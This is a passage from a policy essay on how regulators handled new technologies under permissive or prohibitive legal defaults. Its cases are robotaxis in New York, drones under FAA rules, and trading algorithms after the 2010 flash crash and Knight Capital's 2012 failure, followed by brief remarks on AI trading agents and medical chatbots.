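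Governor Kathy Hochul tried to change this in January 2026 with a budget proposal for commercial pilots outside New York City. Cities such as Buffalo and Albany could have opted in, and each company would have paid a $1 million fee. Hochul withdrew the plan in February, before lawmakers had formally considered it, citing opposition from "stakeholders, including in the legislature". Jefferson (2026), in *Waymo-Backed Group Wrangles Big Names to Sell Albany on Self-Driving Cars*, credits the reversal to an unusual alliance of unions, road-safety advocates and the Uber-backed Independent Drivers Guild. Two Bronx legislators introduced a bill to ban robotaxis.

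In New York City, Waymo received a six-month test permit in 2025 that required a person behind the wheel at all times. The company drove thousands of autonomous miles, submitted 10 reports and met with the transport department more than 20 times. The permit has since expired.

Tesla, meanwhile, needed no permit in New York City. Officials first learned that Cybercabs were there when they spotted them on the road, according to *Are Tesla's Cybercabs racing past NYC regulators?* (Khalifeh, 2026). These cars have steering wheels and a person in the driver's seat who must pay attention throughout, so the city treats the software as driver assistance. Uber made much the same argument in San Francisco ten years earlier and lost. Tesla's case is better, since its New York cars do run as supervised systems, but Cybercabs also carry passengers in Texas with nobody driving. Even in a strict state,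 much depends on how the company describes its product.

In Massachusetts, too, the governor's office had planned to legalise driverless ride-hailing through an economic development bill, but it dropped the provision in spring 2026 after labour leaders objected, including the App Drivers Union, which represents more than 70,000 drivers. Wilkins (2026), in *Thousands of Angry Drivers Forced Massachusetts to Abandon Permit for Driverless Cars*, draws on Boston Globe reporting and calls this a silent victory for the drivers.

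### Labour politics or the legal default?

Popa writes that the reason Waymo cannot operate in New York City "is not technical, it is political", and blames the mayor, the unions and the taxi lobby. There is good evidence for this. In both New York and Massachusetts the governor's office wanted to legalise the cars and gave up when organised drivers objected. If Hochul had ignored them and the legislature had agreed, the rule about a hand on the wheel would have mattered little. Money may have mattered as well. Waymo spent about $1.1 million on lobbying in New York in the first half of 2026, while Uber and a group it funds spent about $13.8 million, mostly to win changes to car insurance law, and got most of what they wanted (Jefferson 2026, *Uber and Waymo Have Spent More Than $15M This Year Lobbying*).

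The default, as well as politics, made the New York drivers' job easier, because they only had to stop a bill. A drivers' union in Phoenix would have to pass one, against a company with hundreds of cars on the road and passengers who use them every day. Legislators usually do nothing, and the default then decides what is legal. Automated cars stayed legal in Arizona when the state's bill failed in 2013, while driverless cars stayed illegal in New York when Hochul withdrew the plan there in 2026.

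Politics may also have shaped the defaults, as Smith suspected. That explanation fits Arizona, where the governor was enthusiastic about driverless cars. It fits New York less well, because its hand-on-the-wheel rule had nothing to do with taxi drivers' jobs. Timing may matter too. California's Senate passed an early version of its bill 37 to 0, according to the Assembly Committee on Transportation's *SB 1298* (2012), when no robotaxis were competing for fares. By the time Hochul made her proposal, New York drivers could watch videos of driverless taxis in Phoenix. California might not be able to pass the same statute today.

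New York City offers a rough comparison, because the same taxi trade faced Uber under one legal default and Waymo under the other. In the early 2010s Uber found that it could register tens of thousands of cars through an existing licensing system for black cars, so it could grow without a new law. In 2015 the City Council considered a limit on the number of these cars. Uber added a feature to its app, named after Mayor Bill de Blasio, which warned riders that they would wait 25 minutes for a car if the limit passed. The council never passed it, and Uber's fleet in the city grew to more than 80,000. The taxi trade had needed a new law to stop Uber, but Waymo needed one to operate, and the trade succeeded in preventing it.

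The two cases also differ in that Uber's cars had drivers, who vote, and by 2026 many of those drivers sided with the taxi trade against Waymo. Still, the comparison supports the view that the default mattered substantially, as did the unions. Bruce Schaller, a transport analyst who studied Uber's rise in the city, told Khalifeh that Tesla may be trying to repeat that rise by building a constituency large enough to "overwhelm the regulators". Tesla does not yet offer rides in New York, but it is advertising for "AI safety operators" in Queens and Buffalo.

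## What happened when aviation regulators read silence on drones as a ban?

It is much harder to argue under aviation law than under traffic law that a new machine is "probably legal". In the United States, nobody may fly a civil aircraft unless its owner has registered it, it has a certificate of airworthiness, and its pilot holds a licence. Under this closed licensing regime, anything that counts as an aircraft is forbidden by default.

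Federal statute defines "aircraft" broadly, as "any contrivance" invented, used or designed for flying. Under that definition, a four-pound foam aeroplane with a camera counts, and someone paid to fly one over a wedding needs the same three documents as the pilot of a small passenger plane.

Getting those documents was nearly impossible. The Federal Aviation Administration (FAA), which regulates American flying, explained why in *Operation and Certification of Small Unmanned Aircraft Systems* (2016), the rule that eventually allowed small drones to fly. It had designed its certificates for crewed aircraft. A commercial pilot's licence required 250 hours of flight time, but the training did not cover how to avoid a collision from the ground or what to do when the radio link failed. Pilots also had to "see and avoid" other aircraft, under a rule dating from 1968. The FAA read this as requiring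 the view from inside a moving aircraft, which a pilot on the ground cannot have. Shipping regulators could have read the lookout rule just as strictly, but they left the question open.

### The 2007 notice

On 13 February 2007 the FAA published a policy notice, *Unmanned Aircraft Operations in the National Airspace System*, that barred anyone from flying a drone in American airspace "without specific authority". What counted as authority depended on who was flying. Public bodies such as the military could apply for a certificate, and the FAA had issued more than 50 of these in two years. Hobbyists could rely on a 1981 advisory circular that encouraged them to stay below 400 feet and away from schools and hospitals.

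Companies needed a certificate of airworthiness to fly drones. The FAA was issuing only experimental certificates for drones and had granted five. It did not let their holders fly for payment, so a business with a certificate still could not sell aerial photographs.

In the notice, the FAA acknowledged that some companies had been flying under the circular for hobbyists, and told them they were mistaken. It also announced a review that might lead to a less demanding permit for small, slow drones that stay within their operator's sight, which is roughly what it adopted nine years later. Private pilots welcomed the notice. Their association had been pressing the FAA to keep unregulated drones out of navigable airspace, according to AOPA's *UAVs must straighten up and fly right, FAA says* (2007).

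The notice treated drone flights differently depending on their purpose. A hobbyist could film a barn for fun without asking permission, but an estate agent who filmed it for business with the same drone violated the FAA's policy. The notice was only a policy. To make a binding rule, an American agency must ordinarily publish a proposal, then invite and consider public comments, which the FAA had not done.

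### Pirker and the paper glider

The first serious legal test came from a flight on 17 October 2011, when Raphael Pirker flew a foam Ritewing Zephyr around the University of Virginia to take aerial pictures for a client. The FAA alleged that he flew it through a tunnel with cars in it, under a crane, within about 100 feet of an active heliport, and straight at a person who had to dodge. In June 2013 it ordered him to pay $10,000 under its general rule against operating an aircraft in a careless or reckless way. It did not charge him with flying commercially without authority, although he was being paid.

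In March 2014 an administrative law judge, Patrick Geraghty, threw out the penalty. He reasoned that the FAA had always treated model aircraft as a separate class, and that no enforceable rule applied to them. He said that if every flying object were an "aircraft", the FAA could prosecute someone for throwing a paper plane or a balsa glider, which he called a "risible argument". According to Imaging Resource (2014), this was the first complaint of its kind the FAA had pursued.

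The FAA appealed to the National Transportation Safety Board, which also hears such cases. In *Huerta v. Pirker* (2014) the Board reversed the judge. It held that the definitions were "as broad as they are clear" and did not exempt model aircraft or require anyone to be on board. It also pointed out that Congress's original 1958 wording covered devices "now known or hereafter invented". Holmes had refused to call an aeroplane a vehicle because ordinary people would not expect the word to cover one, but the statute in that case was criminal and did not mention future inventions.

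The Board did not directly answer the point about paper gliders. It observed that the FAA could exclude some aircraft "in a practical sense" by not bringing charges. On this reading, a child's glider is an aircraft, and the child relies on the FAA choosing not to enforce the rules. That is a serious drawback of a simple definition, though it seems to have harmed nobody.

The Board sent the case back for a hearing on whether Pirker had been reckless, and he settled in January 2015 for $1,100 without admitting wrongdoing. The case left open whether the 2007 notice could by itself forbid paid flying. That question mattered less by then because, if a drone is an aircraft, the statute already requires the certificates. The FAA later cited *Pirker* to make this argument.

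### How much flying the ban failed to stop

Some photographers offered the flight free and charged for the editing, while others ignored the ban and flew anyway. No reliable count of unlawful commercial flights exists, so estimates have to rely on indirect evidence.

The FAA rarely punished drone operators. By April 2016 it had begun 30 enforcement actions over drones and collected $22,805, about $1,270 for each closed case, according to *FAA Lacks a Risk-Based Oversight Process for Civil Unmanned Aircraft Systems* (2016), an audit by the Transportation Department's Office of Inspector General. Over the same period the agency sent at least 625 letters explaining the rules, because its policy was to educate before it punished. It did pursue one operator for $1.9 million over 47 unauthorised flights in congested airspace and over crowded cities, but the investigation took three years. Inspectors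 often could not find the person responsible, since a small drone can take off from almost anywhere and the FAA's radar did not pick it up.

Reports of drone sightings, mostly from pilots, rose from 238 in 2014 to more than 1,100 in 2015, and 71 percent of the sightings the auditors analysed were at or above 400 feet. These figures are weak evidence of widespread lawbreaking because the FAA had not verified the reports. The Government Accountability Office (GAO), which audits federal agencies for Congress, found in *Small Unmanned Aircraft Systems* (2018) that the total had passed 6,000 and that the FAA could not confirm a drone in most cases. Many of the real drones were presumably flown by hobbyists, who did not need the FAA's approval.

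The rush to qualify after the ban ended is more telling. The FAA's general rule for small commercial drones took effect on 29 August 2016, and by 5 December nearly 23,000 people had qualified as commercial drone pilots, according to DroneLife (2016). In the two years before the rule, the FAA had approved about 5,500 operators. The comparison is loose, since one operator may employ several pilots and some of the 23,000 were newcomers, but some of the others had probably been flying commercially without approval.

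### Exemption by exemption

Congress created a way out of the ban. Section 333 of a 2012 aviation act let the Transportation Secretary decide, before any general rule existed, that certain drones could fly safely without a certificate of airworthiness. The FAA began granting exemptions under it in September 2014. Each applicant had to show that its flights would not make the airspace less safe. The section did not relax the requirement for a pilot's licence, so a roofing firm that wanted to photograph roofs by drone still needed someone licensed to fly a crewed aircraft.

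At first the FAA studied each application closely, and some took as long as 215 days. In spring 2015 it introduced "summary grants", which let contractors use a template to process applications that closely resembled ones already approved, for flights in daylight, below 400 feet, within sight, and away from people and airports. The FAA granted 34 exemptions in March 2015 and 314 in May. The monthly figure peaked at 419 that October, according to an industry count reported by Precision Farming Dealer. About 90 percent of the nearly 3,000 companies involved had fewer than ten employees and under $1 million in revenue. The FAA's *Section 333 Authorizations Granted* lists 5,541 in all.

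When thousands of similar applications arrive at once under default deny, the agency probably stops judging each case and copies the same conditions from one permission to the next. Those conditions then work as a general rule that it never formally adopted. Drone applicants still had to pay lawyers and wait. The drone industry's trade association said the exemptions were no substitute for finished rules, even though its members benefited from them.

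The FAA should also have learned a great deal from the exemptions, since it could attach whatever conditions it liked. But the DOT Office of Inspector General found that the FAA did not check, before or after approval, whether operators met or understood those conditions. One operator who flew a mile from a major airport said he had not read his exemption properly. The FAA tracked exemption holders only by mailing address, which was often their lawyer's, even though one holder flew in 12 places across six states in a single month.

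Exemption holders had to file monthly reports on the aircraft they used, where they flew it, and any incidents. Arizona never asked Uber for anything comparable. The reports could have become exposure data, but they went to the FAA's air traffic branch, which did not routinely analyse them and passed them to the safety inspectors only on request. For four months, one operator's reports showed that it was flying at night and without a registration number, both breaches of its exemption. Nobody acted until an inspector looking into a complaint requested the reports.

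The FAA used its power to withhold permission to obtain the data, then left the data in the wrong office. The case supports the argument that default deny lets a regulator demand evidence, but it doesn't show that the regulator will use that evidence.

### Part 107 and the evidence behind it

The general rule, known as Part 107 after its place in the federal regulations, covers drones under 55 pounds. Its original version allowed commercial flight in daylight or twilight, below 400 feet and at up to 100 miles an hour. The drone had to stay in sight of its pilot or an observer and could not pass over bystanders. Pilots had to pass a knowledge test, which the FAA expected to cost about $150 in all. Companies could now fly within these limits by default, without a certificate of airworthiness or an exemption.

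The dates suggest that the exemptions shaped the rule less than the FAA's account implies. The FAA wrote that it drew on more than 4,600 public comments and on its experience with exemptions and certificates, and that the flights it had exempted were similar to those the rule would allow. But it published its proposal on 23 February 2015, when the exemption programme was five months old and still slow. The proposal already had the weight limit, the line-of-sight requirement, the speed limit and the knowledge test, and had already dropped the certificate of airworthiness. The FAA later lowered the ceiling from 500 feet to 400 in the final version. Most of the 5,541 exemptions came after the FAA had designed the rule, so they could reassure the agency but had little chance to influence the design.

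The FAA's main safety argument was that a drone under 55 pounds will do far less damage if it falls on someone than a small passenger plane, which weighs between 1,300 and 6,000 pounds at take-off. The argument is sensible, but it doesn't depend on evidence from exempted flights, so the FAA could have made it in 2007. The review it announced that year was based on the same idea. GAO found that the FAA did not consistently assess how severe and how likely each risk was in its work on small drones. Officials said they sometimes lacked the data and relied on expert judgment, which agency policy allowed.

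When ski resorts and power companies asked in comments for looser rules for their industries, the FAA replied that safety depends on how and where a drone flies and "not the purpose for which the operation is conducted". That is hard to reconcile with its earlier policy, since for nine years the FAA had used purpose to separate legal hobby flights from illegal ones. Congress was partly responsible, because the 2012 act barred the FAA from making new rules for most hobby flying.

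### Flights beyond the pilot's sight

Part 107 kept a smaller default deny inside the new permission. A company could exceed most of its limits only with a waiver, which required showing that the particular flight would be safe. On the first day the FAA granted 76 waivers, mostly for flying at night, according to AIN's *FAA Issues 76 Waivers as Part 107 Drone Rule Takes Effect* (2016). New applicants then did worse. An early FAA tally in Data Privacy and Security Insider shows 36 waivers granted and 71 refused, while 81 requests to fly in controlled airspace succeeded and 854 failed. By April 2017 the agency had received more than 1,000 waiver applications and granted over 300 (AIN, 2017).

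The FAA planned to learn more from waivers than it had from exemptions. It would track which limits people most often asked to exceed and compare the conditions it imposed with later accident reports. Moving from waivers to a general permission worked best for night flight. Pilots first needed a waiver, but since 2021 any commercial drone pilot with the right training and lights has been able to fly at night without one.

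Permission to fly drones out of the operator's sight has taken far longer, and most commercial operators still need an individual waiver. CSIS's *Beyond Line of Sight* notes that this requirement suits disaster work badly, because the area to inspect may stretch for dozens of miles. *Drone Beyond Line of Sight Proposed Rule* (Roberson, Inman and Yepez, 2025) reports that in August 2025 the FAA proposed a general rule, Part 108, that would allow such flights up to 400 feet for drones weighing up to 1,320 pounds with cargo.

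The FAA has missed nearly every deadline for its Part 108 drone rule. Congress wanted the proposal by September 2024, and it came eleven months late. The FAA also missed the 1 February 2026 deadline that a presidential order set for the final rule. The statutory deadline is 7 December 2026, and as of 3 December the rule was still under White House review, which began on 10 July (Ryan (2026), in *FAA Approaches December Deadline for Part 108 Rule*).

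DroneXL (2026) attributes the delay to a dispute over who gives way. Under the proposal, some crewed aircraft that do not broadcast their position electronically would have to yield to drones, with exceptions including near airports and over the most densely populated areas. From 2007, drone operators had to show that their drones would not hit an aeroplane. This clause would put part of that burden on private pilots in old planes, who would have to buy a transmitter or look out for drones. The FAA reopened public comments on the question in January 2026, and GAO later found gaps in the FAA's planning for how drones and crewed aircraft would avoid each other.

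A decade of waivers was unlikely to settle the dispute, because each waiver covers one operator's flights, and the dispute is about what happens when many operators' drones share low airspace with pilots who do not know the drones are there.

### Australia and Rwanda

Australia had rules for drones in 2002, fourteen years before Part 107. They also prohibited commercial drone flights by default, but a firm that met the conditions could get an operator's certificate meant for unmanned aircraft. An American firm in 2007 faced the same prohibition and had nothing useful to apply for. This, more than the default itself, made the American regime a ban.

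In September 2016, a month after Part 107 took effect, Australia went further and let people fly drones under two kilograms for money without an operator's certificate or a remote pilot's licence. They only had to notify the Civil Aviation Safety Authority and follow standard conditions, such as keeping the drone in sight, below 120 metres and at least 30 metres from other people. The Senate began an inquiry within weeks, and its 2018 report called for compulsory registration. Since 2021 owners have had to register any drone they use for business, and pilots of the smallest ones have needed an online accreditation. These rules restored some of the information about who was flying that Australia had given up, but left the permission in place.

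Rwanda began by letting one company, Zipline of California, fly drones for one purpose, delivering blood to hospitals. The flights started in October 2016, with aircraft that follow planned routes by themselves, far out of anyone's sight. In 2018 Rwanda wrote this approach into general, performance-based regulations, under which the regulator sets the level of safety a mission must reach and the operator shows how it will reach it. A fixed rule that a pilot must see the drone would have barred Zipline's flights, regardless of the company's record.

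Nisingizwe and colleagues (2022), writing in *The Lancet Global Health*, counted 12,733 blood orders the drones delivered between March 2017 and December 2019. The average delivery took about 50 minutes, at least 79 minutes less than the estimated time by road, and a year into the service, hospitals were throwing away 67 percent less expired blood. These results do not establish how safe the flights were. Rwanda also had advantages the FAA lacked. Its government was both customer and regulator, it had only one company to oversee, and few other aircraft fly low over its hills, so the right-of-way dispute that has held up Part 108 barely arises there.

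## What happened when trading algorithms were allowed first and regulated later?

Trading algorithms are the nearest precedent for AI agents because they have no body, act with other people's money, and work faster than anyone can watch. A pension fund that wants to sell a million shares gives the job to a program, which decides how to split the sale and when to send each order. In Reed and colleagues' terms for agents, the fund keeps goal autonomy and hands over solution autonomy.

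In the United States, only registered brokers may send orders directly to a stock exchange. But as trading became automatic, nobody had to get approval for the software that decided what to buy or sell. Trading algorithms therefore developed under default allow, in an industry that otherwise required licenses.

### Borrowed identities

American exchanges identify brokers by a code on each order. Brokers began letting customers such as hedge funds use their codes, and the Securities and Exchange Commission (SEC), which regulates American stock markets, became worried about how little the brokers checked. The SEC's *Risk Management Controls for Brokers or Dealers With Market Access* (2010) describes arrangements in which a customer's orders bypassed the broker's systems and went straight to the exchange. Traders called this "naked" access when nobody checked the orders on the way. The broker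 was legally responsible for every trade under its code but might not know what those trades were. Some brokers simply accepted their customers' assurances that suitable controls existed.

Customers liked naked access because it skipped checks that take time, and a few thousandths of a second can decide who gets a price. It also kept their strategies private. The SEC calculated that a faulty algorithm sending 1,000 orders a second, each for 300 shares at $20, would place 120,000 orders worth $720 million if nobody noticed for two minutes. In January 2010 the SEC proposed a rule to end naked access.

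### The crash of 6 May 2010

Four months later, on the afternoon of 6 May, American share prices fell more than 5 percent within minutes and soon recovered. Staff at the SEC and the futures regulator, the CFTC, took almost five months to publish a joint report on the causes. They traced the start of the fall to one investor's program for selling 75,000 futures contracts on the S&P 500 share index, worth about $4.1 billion. The investor had set the program to sell at 9 percent of the volume traded in the previous minute, whatever the price.

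High-frequency traders, whose programs buy and resell within fractions of a second, bought some of the contracts and passed them back and forth among themselves. This raised trading volume, so the selling program sold faster. As prices dropped, many automated traders withdrew. With almost no buyers left, shares in some large companies sold for a cent. A five-second automatic pause at the futures exchange gave buyers time to return. Exchanges later cancelled more than 20,000 trades.

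The program had done what its owner told it to do, and the orders were genuine. A check for mistaken orders would probably have let them through, so the crash was a poor example of the problem the SEC was trying to fix. The SEC cited it mainly to show how quickly prices could move. Markets Media, a trade publication, notes that the SEC was "already on the move" before the crash and that the crash only sped up its work.

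### Checking the order instead of the algorithm

The SEC adopted the Market Access Rule, formally Rule 15c3-5, in November 2010. The rule requires a broker's systems to block an order before it reaches an exchange if the order would exceed a preset credit or capital limit or appears to be a mistake. The broker must control these checks itself, with narrow exceptions, and review them at least once a year. Its chief executive must certify each year that the checks comply with the rule.

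With this rule, the SEC kept default allow for the software, so nobody submits an algorithm for approval, but the broker must check each order before it goes out. The SEC left much to the broker's judgment, since the controls only have to be "reasonably designed" for their purpose.

### How Knight Capital lost $460 million

Knight Capital, a broker, accounted for about ten percent of trading in listed American shares. Its order router, SMARS, split customers' large "parent" orders into small "child" orders and sent them to exchanges and other trading venues. In July 2012 Knight was preparing SMARS for a New York Stock Exchange programme for small investors' orders, due to begin on 1 August.

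The SEC's *In the Matter of Knight Capital Americas LLC* (2013) traces the failure to a function called Power Peg that Knight had stopped using in 2003 but never deleted. Power Peg used a counter to stop sending child orders once the parent order was filled. In 2005 Knight's programmers moved the counter to another part of the system without retesting Power Peg.

For the new programme, Knight reused the software flag that had once switched on Power Peg, and it meant to delete the old code at the same time. From 27 July, Knight installed the new code in stages on the router's eight servers, but a technician missed one, and Knight did not require anyone to check the work.

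On 1 August seven servers handled their orders correctly. On the eighth, the flag switched on Power Peg, which kept sending child orders because it no longer had a working counter. In about 45 minutes, it turned 212 customer orders into more than 4 million trades in 154 stocks. Knight had bought about $3.5 billion of shares it did not want and sold about $3.15 billion of others it did not own. It lost more than $460 million. Its orders also moved prices, so other traders gained or lost money. In 37 of the stocks, the price moved by more than ten percent while Knight made more than half of all trades.

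Knight's staff had a chance to prevent this. From about 8:01 that morning, an internal system sent 97 emails saying "Power Peg disabled", but Knight had not designed them as alerts and staff generally did not read such messages. After the market opened at 9:30, senior staff saw a huge position building up in an account with a $2 million limit. The limit was not connected to the router, so the orders kept going out. Engineers then removed the new code from the seven servers that were working correctly, and those servers began to run Power Peg as well.

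Knight had no procedure for halting the router when it malfunctioned. A kill switch, a control that stops an algorithm's trading immediately, would have limited the loss. Knight already had an automatic shutdown for some strategies in one of its trading groups, but not for the router.

The Market Access Rule had applied to Knight since July 2011, and the last of its requirements had taken effect that November. Knight's compliance staff had concluded that the firm complied, but they had mostly listed the existing controls and confirmed that these worked, without considering what would happen if the router malfunctioned. In October 2011 Knight lost nearly $7.5 million when one of its trading desks used leftover test data to generate real price quotes. Knight fixed that system but did not ask whether others could make similar errors. In March 2012 the chief executive signed the required certificate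 without noticing that, because of a drafting error, it stated only that Knight had "processes" to comply with the rule.

Knight agreed to pay $12 million in October 2013, in what the SEC (2013) described as its first enforcement action under the rule. The penalty was less than 3 percent of what the error had cost the firm. The case weakens the argument that the threat of losses and penalties makes firms careful enough, because Knight stood to lose more from such a mistake than any regulator was likely to fine it.

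Bashur and Eckert (2021) report in *10 Years On, SEC's Market Access Rule Still Lacks Clarity* that brokers paid about $80 million in fines over the rule's first ten years. They criticise the SEC and the industry's own regulators for explaining the rule mainly through enforcement. A broker would often have learned what counted as "reasonably designed" from another broker's fine.

Prior approval of the new algorithm would probably not have saved Knight either. The code worked on seven servers, so an examiner who tested it would have passed it. The fault arose when a technician copied the code to the servers, so Knight needed a check on what the running system was doing.

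### India's approval rule and the investors it missed

India had required such a check four months before Knight's failure. *Broad Guidelines on Algorithmic Trading* (2012), a circular from the Securities and Exchange Board of India, required every algorithm to account for its executed, unexecuted and unconfirmed orders before sending more. Algorithms also had to stop automatically if they got stuck in a loop. Power Peg would have broken both requirements. It is less clear whether an Indian exchange would have discovered this in time, because brokers had to report system changes but the exchange could decide whether to retest the systems.

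India chose default deny. A broker could offer algorithmic trading only with the exchange's prior permission, after the exchange had tested the broker's systems. Brokers that were already using algorithms had to go through the same approval within three months. Each algorithmic order carried an identifier, and exchanges had to be able to shut down a runaway algorithm and cancel its outstanding orders. In an emergency they could disconnect a broker's terminal.

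This worked for software on a broker's own system. But Indian brokers began offering customers an application programming interface (API), which lets a customer's program send orders to the broker. Finsec Law Advisors' *Trade Talk* (2021) gives the example of a spreadsheet that buys one share in each of 500 companies whenever the main share index falls by 2 percent. The broker receives 500 orders and cannot tell whether a program or a person decided to place them. Investors could therefore use algorithms that no exchange had approved, and vendors sold them ready-made strategies, sometimes with false guarantees of high returns.

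Lawyers and commentators disagreed about what the law was. Basu (2021), in *Sebi paper skirts illegality of retail algos*, argued that India had allowed algorithms only for institutional investors, so ordinary investors were using them illegally. Nishith Desai Associates' *SEBI's concerns on Algorithmic Trading by Retail Investors* (2022) treats the problem as one of missing approvals, and says it was unclear whether vendors were giving investment advice and so had to register. SEBI published a consultation paper in December 2021 and warned investors about unregulated platforms in June 2022, but did not settle the matter until February 2025.

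India formally had default deny for ordinary investors, but something close to default allow in practice. This was worse than either default alone in an important respect, because investors had no approved product and nobody to complain to, and the exchanges had no tags for counting the orders. American drone regulators had similar trouble when photographers ignored their ban, although inspectors could sometimes see the drones.

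SEBI first proposed to treat every order sent through an API as algorithmic and to require approval of the algorithm behind it. Brokers replied that this would be unmanageable, since each investor might have a customised strategy. SEBI's *Safer participation of retail investors in Algorithmic trading* (2025) is more selective. Brokers need the exchange's permission for each algorithm they offer, and vendors must join the exchange's list and act as the broker's agent. Investors who write their own algorithms must register them only if they send orders above a certain rate, and may share them only with close family. Exchanges must keep a kill switch for each registered algorithm.

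Brokers and vendors asked for more time, and SEBI (2025) moved the start from August to October 2025, then gave brokers who were not ready until 1 April 2026. Since then, a new way to skip an approval process has appeared, in which brokers classify ordinary investors as "tech-savvy" customers who write their own algorithms. The National Stock Exchange warned brokers against this in November 2026, according to Business Standard's *Street signs* (2026). A broker that fails to get a signed undertaking from such a customer faces a penalty of 5,000 rupees, with a cap of 100,000 rupees, which is a small amount for a large broker.

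### Licensing the trader in Germany, then Europe

Germany licensed the trading firm rather than the algorithm. Until 2013, a high-frequency trader needed no authorisation if it traded only with its own money and provided no financial services to others, according to *New rules for high-frequency trading* by Ortkemper (2012), who works at BaFin, the German financial regulator. The High-Frequency Trading Act, which took effect on 15 May 2013, closed this gap, with a transition period for firms already in business. Firms with a suitable licence from Germany or another EU country did not need another one.

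The act also covered firms that used algorithms at ordinary speeds. They had to set limits on their systems, prevent erroneous orders, and document every change to an algorithm. BaFin could demand a description of an algorithm's strategy, but firms did not need its approval to use the algorithm. The authorities that supervise Germany's exchanges gained the power to prohibit strategies that broke exchange rules.

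Since January 2018, the EU's MiFID II directive has applied a similar approach across the bloc. Firms must tell regulators that they use algorithms, as BaFin's *Algorithmic trading and high-frequency trading* explains, and high-frequency traders need authorisation. An accompanying regulation, 2017/589, requires firms to test their algorithms in an environment separate from live trading, and a person designated by senior management must authorise each release. The firm must then start the algorithm with preset limits on the number and value of its orders and on the number of venues it uses. Each firm must also have a "kill functionality" that can immediately cancel all its unexecuted orders at every venue.

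The limits at release would probably have helped Knight more than the kill switch. Knight's router was making about 1,500 trades a second on average, so if someone had pressed the switch after five minutes, more than 400,000 trades would already have happened. Cancelling unexecuted orders would not have undone those trades.

### Did markets work better?

The best evidence on the effect of a single rule comes from the United States, where brokers had to start checking orders against credit and capital limits in November 2011. *Unfiltered market access and liquidity* (Chakrabarty, Jain and colleagues, 2021) studied the change. The checks slowed orders and made some strategies that depended on speed unviable, and trading then became cheaper.

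To see why, suppose a dealer offers to sell a share for $20.01 just before good news raises its value to $20.05. A fast trader can buy it before the dealer changes the price. Dealers who expect this charge everyone slightly more to cover the loss. Once the checks slowed fast traders down, dealers had time to update their prices and could charge less, and they passed the whole saving on to the people trading with them.

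Brokers' customers had reason to resent the obligation, but it lowered trading costs for other investors. This is evidence that later regulation does not always harm users. However, the study measures trading costs, not the risk of sudden errors, and Knight's failure came nine months after the change.

The evidence from Germany is less direct. Bloomberg's *Bundesbank Says High-Frequency Trading Can Enhance Volatility* (2016) summarises a study by the German central bank of futures on German government bonds and shares. The study found that high-frequency trading usually improved pricing, but the firms that normally stand ready to buy and sell tended to pull out when prices became volatile, which made the volatility worse, much as had happened on 6 May 2010. The German bond market went through several weeks of sharp swings in spring 2015, according to the Bundesbank (2016), two years after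 the licensing law took effect.

Clapham, Haferkorn and Zimmermann (2020) found in *Does Speed Matter?* that only high-frequency traders narrowed the gap between buying and selling prices in the first seconds after a large order used up the available offers. The number of shares on offer took longer to recover. Neither study isolates the effect of licensing, so they are better evidence for why a regulator might want to supervise fast traders than for whether Germany's way of doing it worked. The evidence from India is mostly about compliance, and that record is poor for small investors.

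### What regulators could see afterwards

The regimes differ more clearly in the records they produced. American regulators had no single record of orders across all markets in 2010, which is partly why their account of the crash took months. Five years later, prosecutors charged Navinder Sarao, a London trader whom the joint report had not mentioned, with manipulating the same futures market on the day of the crash by placing large sell orders that he intended to cancel. In 2012 the SEC ordered the exchanges to build a consolidated audit trail, a database of every order from placement to execution or cancellation, but brokers did not begin reporting to it until 2020, after Knight had failed and merged with a competitor.

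German exchanges had a different problem. Ortkemper noted that their surveillance staff could not tell whether an algorithm had created an order, or which of a firm's algorithms it came from, so they could not safely block only the faulty one. Since April 2014, traders on the Frankfurt exchange have had to mark each algorithm's orders and must explain its strategy and limits on request, according to Deutsche Börse's *High-frequency trading*. Under MiFID II, firms also identify the algorithm behind a trade in their reports to regulators.

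India had order tags from 2012, earlier than Germany, but its regulators still could not identify the orders that small investors' programs sent through APIs. A tag only helps if the person who attaches it knows that the order came from an algorithm. Germany introduced its tags without requiring prior approval of algorithms, and the United States could have required an audit trail while leaving algorithms free to trade. Regulators can demand records under either default, but American regulators waited for a crash before doing so.

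### AI agents that trade

The existing rules are broad enough to cover AI agents. SEBI's definition covers any order generated by "automated execution logic". German law covers trading in which a computer algorithm sets the terms of an order with little or no human involvement. The American rule applies to brokers regardless of how their customers' orders are generated. On a plain reading, an AI agent's order to buy shares through an American broker must pass the same checks as an order from any other program.

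But some of these duties fit AI agents badly. In India, the provider of a "black box" algorithm, one whose logic the user cannot see, must register as a research analyst, keep a detailed report on the algorithm, and register it again whenever its logic changes. A conventional algorithm's logic changes when a programmer edits it, but an agent built on a language model might trade differently after the supplier updates the model or after the agent reads a news story. SEBI's circular does not specify whether either counts as a change in logic. MiFID II's testing duties apply to investment firms, so someone who lets a general-purpose agent trade in a personal account has no such duty.

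SEBI is preparing separate guidelines on AI in capital markets. According to Moneycontrol's *SEBI AI Guidelines* (2026), they will make companies accountable for the AI they use, require them to disclose it, and require human oversight of important decisions. Business Today's *SEBI's AI rules* (2026) raises the question of who pays when an automated recommendation turns out to be wrong. Human oversight makes sense for investment advice, which a person can read before acting on it. It would help less with an agent that places its own orders at high speed. Knight's senior staff, for example, watched the positions grow on 1 August 2012 but could not work out where they were coming from.

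## What happens when the law reserves a task for a licensed person?

When the American company Doctronic applied to Utah for a waiver, its chatbot had already handled more than 14 million conversations about people's health. Anyone could describe a rash and read what might be causing it, but the chatbot could not renew a prescription for blood-pressure pills, because only licensed professionals may prescribe.

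Licensing laws for doctors and lawyers are closed licensing regimes. Medical laws typically define the practice of medicine to include diagnosing, treating and prescribing, and forbid anyone without a licence from practising it. Laws for both professions keep AI agents out without mentioning them, because applicants must have a degree and pass examinations designed for people. The FAA's aircraft certificates, also part of a closed licensing regime, kept out commercial drones in much the same way.

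The law firm Quarles' *Utah Authorizes AI-Based Prescription Renewals* raises the question of whether statutory definitions of "prescriber" already exclude AI. A ban on unlicensed persons does not obviously cover software, but that argument gives little protection to the company that runs the software, because the company is itself a legal person. Companies more often argue that their product only informs people and does not practise the profession.

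Courts have differed on when legal self-help products count as practising law. In the 1960s Norman Dacey, who was not a lawyer, published *How to Avoid Probate!*, a book of legal forms with instructions. New York's highest court held in 1967 that this was not the practice of law because the book did not advise any particular reader. In 1999 a federal judge in Texas ruled against Quicken Family Lawyer, a program that asked users questions and filled in legal documents based on their answers. Within months, the Texas legislature changed the law so that software does not count as practising law if it conspicuously states that it is no substitute for a lawyer's advice.

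A chatbot is much more like the program than the book, because it applies general knowledge to one person's facts. Its makers therefore rely heavily on disclaimers, but these cannot protect them once the software does something that requires a licence, such as issuing a prescription.

### Renewing prescriptions in Utah

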